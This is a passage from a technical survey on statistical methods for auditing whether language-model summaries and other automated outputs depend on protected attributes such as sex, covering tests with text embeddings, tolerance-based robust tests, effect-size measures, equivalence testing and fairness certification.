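| General and learned | Learned | 3.5 | 5.4 | 10.7 | 17.5 |
| Learned | Learned | 4.6 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 20.0 |

All sixteen tests reject, and the largest p-value is 0.0002. But the first two rows differ greatly. For sex and Gemma, adding the learned embeddings cut the statistic from 24.7 to 4.2. A richer description of the summary could hardly weaken the evidence that much, so the drop must come mainly from the speech side. The embeddings from four well-regarded models had left out information in the speech about the speaker's sex, and much of the 24.7 came from this incomplete adjustment rather than from the summary's dependence on sex given the speech.

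The remaining 4.2 could also be a false alarm if the embeddings still miss information in the speeches, but Simnacher and colleagues think they miss little. When they described the summary with only the learned embedding, removing the four general embedders from the speech side raised the statistic only from 3.5 to 4.6, so the general embedders add little to the learned one. However, both could miss the same information, and the simulation suggests how much that might matter. In the simulation, combining general and learned embeddings still gave a 38% error rate with 10,000 speeches, which corresponds to an average statistic of about 1.3. With 50,839 speeches, the same loss of information would give about 3.0, which is not far below the results for sex and Gemma but well below those for party.

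German grammar could cause this, for example. A summary that refers to "the speaker" usually has to use either the masculine *der Redner* or the feminine *die Rednerin*. If Gemma, with 12 billion parameters, predicts the speaker's sex from the speech better than a classifier with 134 million, the noun in its summary will help predict sex even after adjustment for the classifier's embedding. The null hypothesis would still be true, because Gemma's prediction is based entirely on the speech.

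Errors in the regressions are a less likely explanation. The test fits up to 1,888 coordinates on an evaluation half of about 25,000 speeches, but the statistics are not largest where there are the most coordinates. In the simulation, tests with a sufficient embedding and fewer speeches per coordinate still had error rates close to 5%.

The embedders could also be the source of the dependence. They too may have memorised parliamentary records, and may encode a speaker's sex more strongly in the summary's embedding than in the speech's. The similar results for Gemma and Qwen do not rule this out, because the study used the same embedders for both.

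A more serious problem is that the test treats 50,839 speeches as independent, although at most 4,030 people gave them. Simnacher and colleagues also split the data by speech, so the same people appear in the training and test sets. A design effect of 6.5 would bring the statistic of 4.2 down to the threshold, while the statistic for party, 11.9, would require a design effect of 52. Splitting the data and clustering the standard errors by speaker would have shown how much of the evidence remains.

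### How large the false correlation can be

The formula that the previous section applied to omitted qualifications comes from Thams and Lundborg's October 2026 work on insufficient embeddings. Their test, which is closely related to the generalised covariance measure, predicts both X and A from ψ(Z) and computes the correlation between the residuals. Here X is a single number, such as the warmth of a summary.

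Define what the embedding discards about each variable as

D_X = E[X | Z] − E[X | ψ(Z)] and D_A = E[A | Z] − E[A | ψ(Z)].

Each is the difference between the best prediction from the full speech and the best prediction from its embedding. The residuals then split into two parts:

X − E[X | ψ(Z)] = (X − E[X | Z]) + D_X,

A − E[A | ψ(Z)] = (A − E[A | Z]) + D_A.

Multiplying the two lines gives four products to average over all speeches. The product of X − E[X | Z] and D_A averages zero because the speech determines D_A, and X − E[X | Z] averages zero for every speech. The product of A − E[A | Z] and D_X averages zero for the same reason. If the null hypothesis is true, the product of X − E[X | Z] and A − E[A | Z] also averages zero, which leaves only E[D_X D_A].

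To turn this into a correlation, divide by the standard deviations of the two residuals. Let R²_X be the share of the variance of X's residual that comes from D_X, let R²_A be the corresponding share for A, and let λ be the correlation between D_X and D_A. Then

size of the false correlation = |λ| √(R²_X R²_A).

The square root is the geometric mean of the two shares. In the childcare example, the speech fully determines whether the summary mentions childcare, so R²_X = 1. The probability that the speaker is a woman is 60% with a mention and 40% without. Both are 10 points from 50%, so R²_A = 0.1²/0.25 = 0.04. Both discarded parts depend on the same mention, so λ = 1. The formula gives √0.04 = 0.2, which is also the ordinary correlation between sex and mentioning childcare.

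The embedding doesn't have to be sufficient for this test. The false correlation is zero if the embedding loses nothing that helps to predict the average of X, or nothing that helps to predict the average of A. It is also zero if the two losses are uncorrelated. For example, an embedding might lose a speaker's sarcasm, which affects only the warmth of the summary, and a reference to military service, which reveals only the speaker's sex. These losses create no false correlation if they are uncorrelated across speeches. Like the generalised covariance measure, though, the test misses dependence that leaves the residuals uncorrelated.

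### Testing with a tolerance

An auditor can't calculate the two shares from ordinary data, since they depend on the best possible predictions from the full text. Thams and Lundborg therefore ask the auditor to declare in advance a limit B on their geometric mean, called an insufficiency tolerance. Under the null hypothesis, the false correlation cannot exceed B if the tolerance is right. If r is the size of the estimated correlation and s its standard error, the p-value of their robust test is

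p = 2 − Φ((r − B)/s) − Φ((r + B)/s).

With B = 0, this is the usual two-sided p-value.

In the worked example, the auditor assumes that, for both X and A, predictions from the embedding have a mean squared error at most 10% higher than that of the best predictions from the text. Each share is then at most 1 − 1/1.1 ≈ 0.091, and so is their geometric mean. The estimated correlation is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.02, which puts it six standard errors from zero, so an ordinary test rejects overwhelmingly. With the tolerance, the two terms are Φ(1.45) and Φ(10.55), so p ≈ 0.07 and the test doesn't reject at the 5% level.

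The robustness value is the smallest tolerance at which the test stops rejecting, here 0.12 − 1.645 × 0.02 ≈ 0.087. An auditor can report it without choosing a tolerance, and readers can decide whether the embedding might have lost that much. The term comes from Cinelli and Hazlett's work on regression. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes their version as the minimum strength an omitted variable needs to overturn a result. A variable with a weaker link than this to the outcome would need a stronger link to the treatment to overturn the result, and vice versa.

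The information missing from an embedding, unlike a variable that nobody recorded, is still in the text. If adding a second embedding improves the predictions of both X and A, the improvement sets a minimum for any credible tolerance. However, the estimate of this minimum can be very inaccurate. In an experiment with real newsgroup posts and simulated outcomes, Thams and Lundborg added a 768-number embedding that contained everything the first had missed. The true geometric mean of the two improvements was 0.109, but the median estimate was zero at every sample size up to 10,000, because the error from fitting so many extra coefficients cancelled out the gain. They recommend adding only two numbers instead, which are predictions of X and A from the text, made by models that the auditor has trained on separate data.

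The choice of regression also matters. In the same experiment, ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, rejected a true null hypothesis 73% of the time with 10,000 posts, even though the embedding was sufficient. Least squares avoids this shrinkage but needs many more texts than the embedding has coordinates.

A large tolerance reduces the robust test's power. In a simulation with 1,000 observations and a sufficient embedding, the ordinary test detected an effect 90% of the time, compared with 4% for the robust test with a tolerance of 0.1.

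### Generated text with no true dependence

Thams and Lundborg also built a dataset of generated texts in which the null hypothesis was certain to be true. For each of 3,000 newsgroup posts, they had Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, write a reader's comment in a randomly chosen persona and, in a separate call, a newsletter summary. The two texts shared only the post and the model. X was the comment's sentiment score, and the summary's sentiment score took the place of A.

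Without adjustment, the two scores had a correlation of 0.516, because a cheerful post tends to get both a cheerful comment and a cheerful summary. Adjusting for the full post should bring the correlation to zero. Adjusting for an embedding of the post left it at 0.215 with one widely used sentence embedder and 0.232 with another. The test falsely rejected independence with every embedding tried.

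These included the generator's own internal states, averaged over the words of the prompt and reduced to between 64 and 768 numbers. Adjusting for them left correlations about as large as adjusting for the sentence embeddings did, even though the model had written the summary from those states. Averaging may lose details that the model can access word by word, or 3,000 posts may be too few for the regressions to extract the relevant information.

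*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which studies the causal effects of generated texts, warns against adjusting directly for the model's full internal representation. That representation determines the text feature under study, so adjusting for it leaves no comparable cases with and without the feature.

To find the true size of the false correlation, Thams and Lundborg generated 20 more comments and 20 more summaries for each post, 120,000 texts in all. The correlation λ between the discarded parts ranged from 0.64 to 0.72, depending on the embedding. The formula predicted the average false correlation in new datasets to within 0.006 for every embedding.

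The robust test's false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5% when the tolerance equalled the actual false correlation. With the tolerance set to the geometric mean of the two shares, which allows for λ = 1, the test gave no false alarms but detected only the strongest real dependence. With half that tolerance, it gave almost as many false alarms as the ordinary test. An auditor without the regenerated texts would have had little basis for choosing among these tolerances.

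False correlations of 0.2 may not be typical. The sentiment of a post strongly affects both a comment and a summary, whereas many features of a summary have little to do with the speaker's sex. The embedders in this experiment were also not trained on the tested variables, unlike the learned embeddings in the parliamentary study.

### Reading the parliamentary rejections

The formula gives a rough idea of how little an embedding would have to miss to explain the parliamentary result for sex. Dividing the Gemma statistic of 4.2 by the square root of the 25,000 or so speeches in the evaluation half gives a residual correlation of about 0.026. If λ were 0.7, as in the experiment with generated text, a loss of about 4% of the residual variance on each side would produce the whole correlation. The robustness value is about 0.016. To defend the rejection, an auditor would have to argue that the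 full speech could not reduce the prediction errors by even 2%. (The projected covariance measure weights speeches differently from the residual correlation test, so these figures are approximate.)

Researchers also disagree about whether the null hypothesis can be false at all. Thams and Lundborg point out that, for a model with fixed weights, a summary depends only on the speech and on fresh random noise. On their view, the null hypothesis then holds by construction, even if the model has memorised every speech in the archive, so all sixteen rejections are false positives.

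Simnacher and colleagues treat the model's weights as a product of the same history as the speeches. A woman may give a speech that a man could equally well have given. If a man had given it, the official record would have carried a man's name, and a model trained on that record would write "he" instead of "she". Across these possible histories, the summary contains information about the speaker that the speech does not. This is closer to the ordinary idea of a leak. But every summary in the study comes from one of two sets of weights, each the result of a single history, so Thams and Lundborg doubt that a threshold designed for independent observations is appropriate.

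Under either view, the results support only the conclusion that, in this archive, the summaries contain information about sex and party that the chosen embeddings and regressions did not extract from the speeches. The evidence is much stronger for party than for sex. The results do not show that the models added this information, let alone that they had memorised it.

### Regenerated summaries and shared sources

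Regenerating summaries can measure part of what the embedding misses. If X and X′ are scores for two independently sampled summaries of the same speech, then

Cov(X, X′) = Var(E[X | Z]).

The sampling noise differs between the two summaries, so the variance they share comes from the speech and the model. The auditor can compare this shared variance with the part that ψ(Z) predicts, which gives R²_X. Nobody can regenerate the speaker's sex, so R²_A remains unknown. Since R²_A cannot exceed 1, the false correlation is at most √R²_X, but this limit will rarely be useful. To rule out a false correlation of 0.026, R²_X would have to be below 0.0007. This method cannot use Gemma's summaries, because a model that always chooses the most probable word produces the same summary each time.

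A summary from a different model could be more useful. Thams and Lundborg show that an auditor may adjust for a text generated from Z with independent noise, in addition to ψ(Z). Summaries from a second model that was not trained on the parliamentary record would contain the main points of each speech, including some that the embeddings captured poorly, but no memorised information about the speaker. If Gemma's summaries still predicted sex after adjustment for these, memorisation would become a more plausible explanation. Extra summaries from Gemma would not work, because they would contain the same memorised information and adjusting for them would remove its effect.

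An auditor could also test speeches that new members of parliament gave after the model's training data ended. If the model has seen no text by or about these speakers, memorisation can't explain a rejection. If the test rejects as strongly on these speeches as on the old ones, that would suggest the rejection comes from the embeddings.

When several outputs share a source and the attribute varies among them, the auditor can compare those outputs with each other instead of embedding the source. Thams and Lundborg used 49,050 replies to 18,743 comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit discussion forum, to test whether polite replies get higher scores, given the comment being answered. Comparing replies to the same comment gave a correlation of 0.094, and shuffling the politeness ratings among those replies provides an exact test if they are exchangeable. Adjusting for embeddings of the comment instead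 gave between 0.062 and 0.072, so in this case information missing from the embeddings hid part of a real association.

This design doesn't work for the parliamentary speeches, because each speech has one speaker, so all its summaries have the same label. It suits audits in which the attribute belongs to the reader. If a service summarises the same document for many users, the auditor can shuffle the users' sex labels among the summaries of each document.

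## How large the dependence is, and how to show that it is small

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data, so it is a poor audit finding on its own. Suppose a care service offers home visits to 51% of women and 49% of men:

| People in each group | p-value for "no gap" | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.53 | −4.2 to 8.2 points |
| 50,000 | 0.0000000003 | 1.4 to 2.6 points |

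The observed gap is 2 points in both rows. The larger audit finds very strong evidence of a gap, although many people would consider a gap of at most 2.6 points tolerable. The smaller audit finds no significant gap, but its data are compatible with a gap of 8 points. With 500 people in each group, its test would miss a true gap of 5 points about two times in three.

### Scales for reporting dependence

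The demographic parity gap is the easiest effect size to interpret, but it describes only one decision. For an embedding, the auditor can report the classifier advantage, which is 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. For the best possible classifier, this equals the total variation distance between the two groups' embedding distributions.

Raw HSIC has no natural scale because it changes with the kernel. The normalised version,

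HSIC(X, A) / √[HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(A, A)],

runs from 0 to 1. Distance correlation applies the same formula to squared distance covariances and takes the square root of the result. The next table shows how each measure describes a service that makes offers to 60% of one group and 40% of the other:

| Measure | Range | Equal groups | Group with fewer offers is 5% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 0 to 100 points | 20 | 20 |
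| Classifier advantage | 0 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Distance correlation | 0 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Normalised HSIC, linear kernels | 0 to 1 | 0.04 | 0.008 |

The last two measures shrink when one group is rare, because the attribute then accounts for little of the overall variation. Here, a normalised HSIC of only 0.008 corresponds to a 20-point disadvantage for the minority.

Distance correlation is also biased upward in small samples. With 200 summaries, half by each sex, and embeddings of 768 independent normal coordinates, the usual estimate is about 0.26 even if the embeddings don't differ by sex. The auditor should report the average estimate over shuffled labels beside it or use a bias-corrected estimate.

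For an attribute such as age, Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, use the variance of the average prediction across values of the attribute:

DPVar = Var(E[Ŷ | A]).

DPVar is estimated by learning to predict the model's output from the protected attribute A on half of the evaluation data, then computing the variance of these predictions on the other half. The halves are then swapped and the two estimates averaged. The square root of DPVar is in the same units as the output. If the square root is 0.05 for a warmth score, the average scores for different ages typically differ from the overall average by about 0.05. DPVar is zero whenever the average scores are equal across ages, even if the scores vary more at some ages than at others.

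### Converting HSIC into a parity gap

Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, prove a bound that turns HSIC into a more interpretable number. For a model's output Ŷ and a protected attribute with G groups,

gap ≤ c × √HSIC(Ŷ, A), where c = √{[(G − 1)(1/p₁² + 1/p₂²) + 2/(p₁p₂)] / G}.

Here p₁ and p₂ are the population shares of the two smallest groups, HSIC uses linear kernels, and the gap is the largest difference between any two groups' average outputs. If the output is a yes-or-no decision coded as 1 or 0, this gap is the demographic parity gap.

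The constant c is √[(4 + 4 + 8)/2] ≈ 2.83 for two equal groups and about 14.9 for a 5% minority and a 95% majority. With only two groups, the bound is an equality, because √HSIC is then √2 × p₁p₂ times the gap. The large constant for a rare group offsets the small p₁p₂, but it also magnifies estimation errors. An error of 0.01 in √HSIC changes the implied gap by about 3 points for equal groups and 15 points for a 5% minority.

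With more groups, the bound becomes loose because it assumes the worst case, that the largest gap is between the two rarest groups. The version of the COMPAS data in *FAIRSPLIT* has four groups, with shares of 58.8%, 21.7%, 14.6% and 5.0%, so c is about 20. If only the two largest groups differed from the overall average, the correct multiplier would be about 4.5, and the bound would overstate their gap by a factor of 4.5.

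A second bound, for linear classifiers, uses the HSIC of the embedding instead of the output. It multiplies the first bound by B√(Kd), where B is the largest weight in the classifier, K is the number of outputs and d is the number of coordinates in use. This step assumes that every weight is as large as B and that the weights align with the group difference. In tests on trained models, the second bound was 2.0 times the actual gap for sex in the Adult income data and 14.3 times the gap in COMPAS. These were gaps in average raw scores, and the gap in final decisions can be larger or smaller.

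The gap between groups can be small for linear classifiers but large for nonlinear ones. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a model to keep information about the protected attribute out of the part of the embedding used for prediction. On four tasks with images of faces, linear classifiers predicted sex from that part with a balanced accuracy of 50% to 64%, but small neural networks reached 89% to 97%. A user with a nonlinear classifier could therefore produce a gap of at least 78 points between the sexes.

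### Reversing the hypotheses

To show that a gap is small, the auditor has to make "the gap is large" the null hypothesis. An equivalence test with tolerance ε has the hypotheses

H₀: |gap| ≥ ε, against H₁: |gap| < ε.

At the 5% level, the test rejects H₀ if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −ε and ε. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test consists of two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each direction. The audit of Chilean surnames described earlier used this approach.

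Suppose the tolerance for home visits is 5 points. With 50,000 people in each group, the 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.5 points, so the auditor can certify that the gap is within the tolerance, even though the ordinary test rejected equality. With 500 in each group, the interval runs from −3.2 to 7.2 points, so the auditor cannot certify the gap. The ordinary test does not reject equality at this sample size, but that no longer counts as a favourable result. If the true gap is 2 points, the auditor needs about 3,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of certifying it.

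The auditor has to fix the tolerance before seeing the data, since a large enough tolerance makes any gap acceptable. The usual permutation test is also unsuitable here, because shuffling the labels simulates having no gap, while the null hypothesis is now that the gap is at least 5 points.

### Auditing with empirical likelihood

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, calculate confidence intervals for a group's disparity by reweighting the data. Suppose 60 of 100 women in a sample receive an offer, and the reference rate is known to be 50%. To test whether the women's true rate is also 50%, the method looks for weights that bring their weighted rate down to 50% while staying as close to equal as possible. It multiplies the weight of each woman with an offer by 5/6 and that of each woman without one by 5/4. The test statistic measures how much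 the weights had to change:

−2 × [60 log(5/6) + 40 log(5/4)] ≈ 4.03.

In large samples, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom if the hypothesis is true. The statistic exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the auditor rejects a disparity of zero. The confidence interval consists of every disparity that the auditor would not reject using the same calculation.

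The method requires no particular distribution for the outcomes, but the records must be independent, the outcome must be bounded and vary within each group, and no group can be vanishingly small. In simulations with 2,000 to 8,000 observations and up to ten groups, its 95% confidence regions contained the true disparities 93.7% to 95.5% of the time. The figure for a competing bootstrap method, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, was 89.4% to 93.3%. With ten groups and 4,000 observations, the simulation took about two seconds for a variant with a closed-form solution, 28 minutes for the original method and 50 minutes for the bootstrap.

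The paper's certification procedure declares a model fair when the test fails to reject a disparity of zero, so the less data an auditor collects, the more easily an unfair model passes. For proper certification, the auditor can use a one-sided test in the paper's supplement, although Tang and colleagues present it as a way to find groups with low disparities. Its null hypothesis is that the disparity is at least a tolerance ε, and it rejects this when the statistic exceeds 2.71. For the 100 women, the statistic is 4.52 at a tolerance of 20 points and 1.08 at 15 points. The auditor can therefore certify that their offer rate exceeds the reference by less than 20 points, but not by less than 15.

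Another problem arises when the reference rate is itself an estimate. Among defendants labelled high-risk in the COMPAS data, Tang and colleagues found that the share who reoffended was 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points higher for African-American defendants than for white defendants, with 95% confidence. But they calculated this interval as if the white rate were known exactly. In the counts published by ProPublica, which released the data, 1,369 of 2,174 African-American defendants labelled high-risk reoffended, as did 505 of 854 white defendants. A standard 95% interval that allows for uncertainty in both rates runs from just below 0 to 7.7 points, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level.

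In October 2026, three of the same researchers published a stricter theory in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026). It requires the error in the reference rate to be much smaller than the ordinary sampling error. A rate estimated from a similar number of people in the same audit does not meet this requirement. The null hypothesis is that the disparity lies between 0 and a tolerance. If the lower confidence bound is above the tolerance, the auditor certifies a violation. If it is between 0 and the tolerance, the data show a disparity but do not show that it is unacceptable. Certifying compliance requires an upper bound below the tolerance, so neither this result nor a lower bound of 0 is enough.

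The October paper also proposes more sensitive tests for early warnings. These split a group into pairs and combine evidence from the sums of the paired outcomes with evidence from their differences. But the differences average zero whatever the group's disparity, so they add only noise, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time even for a group with no disparity. With the paper's settings, the more powerful of the two tests has a false alarm rate of 12.6% when the disparity equals the tolerance. An ordinary one-sided test at the 12.6% level would detect more violations and, in large samples, almost never flag a group well within the tolerance.

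### Many groups at once

An auditor who checks every combination of race, sex and age will find some large gaps by chance. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to calculate confidence bounds that hold for all groups together. They resample the data many times, and each time they scale the errors for group size and record the largest one across all groups. The 95th percentile of these largest errors sets the margin for every group. Overlapping groups have similar errors, so the margin can be smaller than with a Bonferroni correction.

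They set different standards for favourable and unfavourable findings. To certify that a group's disparity is within a tolerance, they reverse the hypotheses and limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate. They consider false flags less harmful, so they limit only the expected share of flags that are false. In COMPAS, they looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average, allowing 10% of flags to be false. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among African-American defendants, the disparity was concentrated in the younger groups.

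These guarantees also hold only in large samples. In one simulation with a 10% limit, the procedure issued at least one false certificate in 17% of trials with 400 observations and 9.5% with 1,600. Cherian and Candès prove that their limit on false flags holds for overlapping groups if the outcome is binary, but the corresponding results for empirical likelihood require groups that don't overlap.

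### Certifying an embedding for every classifier

All these methods audit particular outputs. A supplier of embeddings may want to guarantee that no classifier built on them can have a parity gap above a certain size, which requires an upper bound on the total variation distance.

Jovanović and colleagues obtain a certificate from the finite-valued embeddings described earlier. A decision tree sorts people into cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same embedding, so a classifier that uses the embeddings can only choose which cells to accept. Suppose there are three cells, containing 50%, 30% and 20% of women and 40%, 30% and 30% of men. The largest possible gap in acceptance rates in this sample is then 10 points. Three cells allow six choices besides accepting or rejecting everyone. For a sample of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, a simple bound on the sampling error of all six (Hoeffding's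 inequality with a Bonferroni correction) adds 7 points, which gives a certificate of 17 points. With 1,000 cells, the same method would add 83 points.

The certificate from Jovanović and colleagues uses confidence limits on the share of each group in each cell. It holds for any sample size, distribution and classifier, as long as the people in the sample are independent draws from the population where the classifier will be used. The auditor must also compute it on data that was not used to build the tree. However, the cells discard most of the detail in an ordinary embedding.

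Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, keep continuous embeddings and let the user choose both the tolerance and the confidence level. They train an embedder and an adversary (a classifier that tries to predict the protected attribute) on one part of the data. They use the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the adversary's parity gap. If this bound exceeds the tolerance, the method returns no embedder.

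The guarantee assumes that the adversary is the best possible classifier, since a stronger one could exceed the bound. The certificate also assumes independent records and a sample large enough for a t-test. In experiments on three datasets, the gaps stayed within the tolerance in at least 90% of runs, as intended, while the certificates from the decision-tree method were often several times larger than the tolerance. But the experiments used a limited set of trained classifiers, so they cannot confirm that the guarantee holds against every possible classifier.

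### A legal ratio is not a test

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor has to report an impact ratio for each category of sex, of race or ethnicity, and of their combinations:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category.

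For tools that produce scores, the share of people scoring above the median replaces the selection rate. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, and the state comptroller found its enforcement ineffective in a December 2025 audit.

The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no confidence interval or hypothesis test, but readers often compare the results with the 0.8 threshold in the federal four-fifths rule. If a tool selects half of all applicants regardless of sex, and 50 women and 50 men apply, the ratio of the lower observed rate to the higher will fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. With 50,000 applicants of each sex, the difference between selection rates of 50% and 42.5% would be far too large to attribute to chance, but their ratio would be 0.85, which is above the threshold.

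The same gap also gives a different ratio depending on how selective the tool is. Rates of 51% and 49% give a ratio of 0.96, while rates of 4% and 2% give 0.5. An auditor can test compliance with the four-fifths rule by checking whether the confidence interval for the ratio lies entirely above 0.8. For rates of 51% and 49% with 500 people in each group, the 90% interval runs from 0.87 to 1.07, so the 1,000 people who were too few to show that the gap is less than 5 points are enough to show that the ratio is above 0.8.
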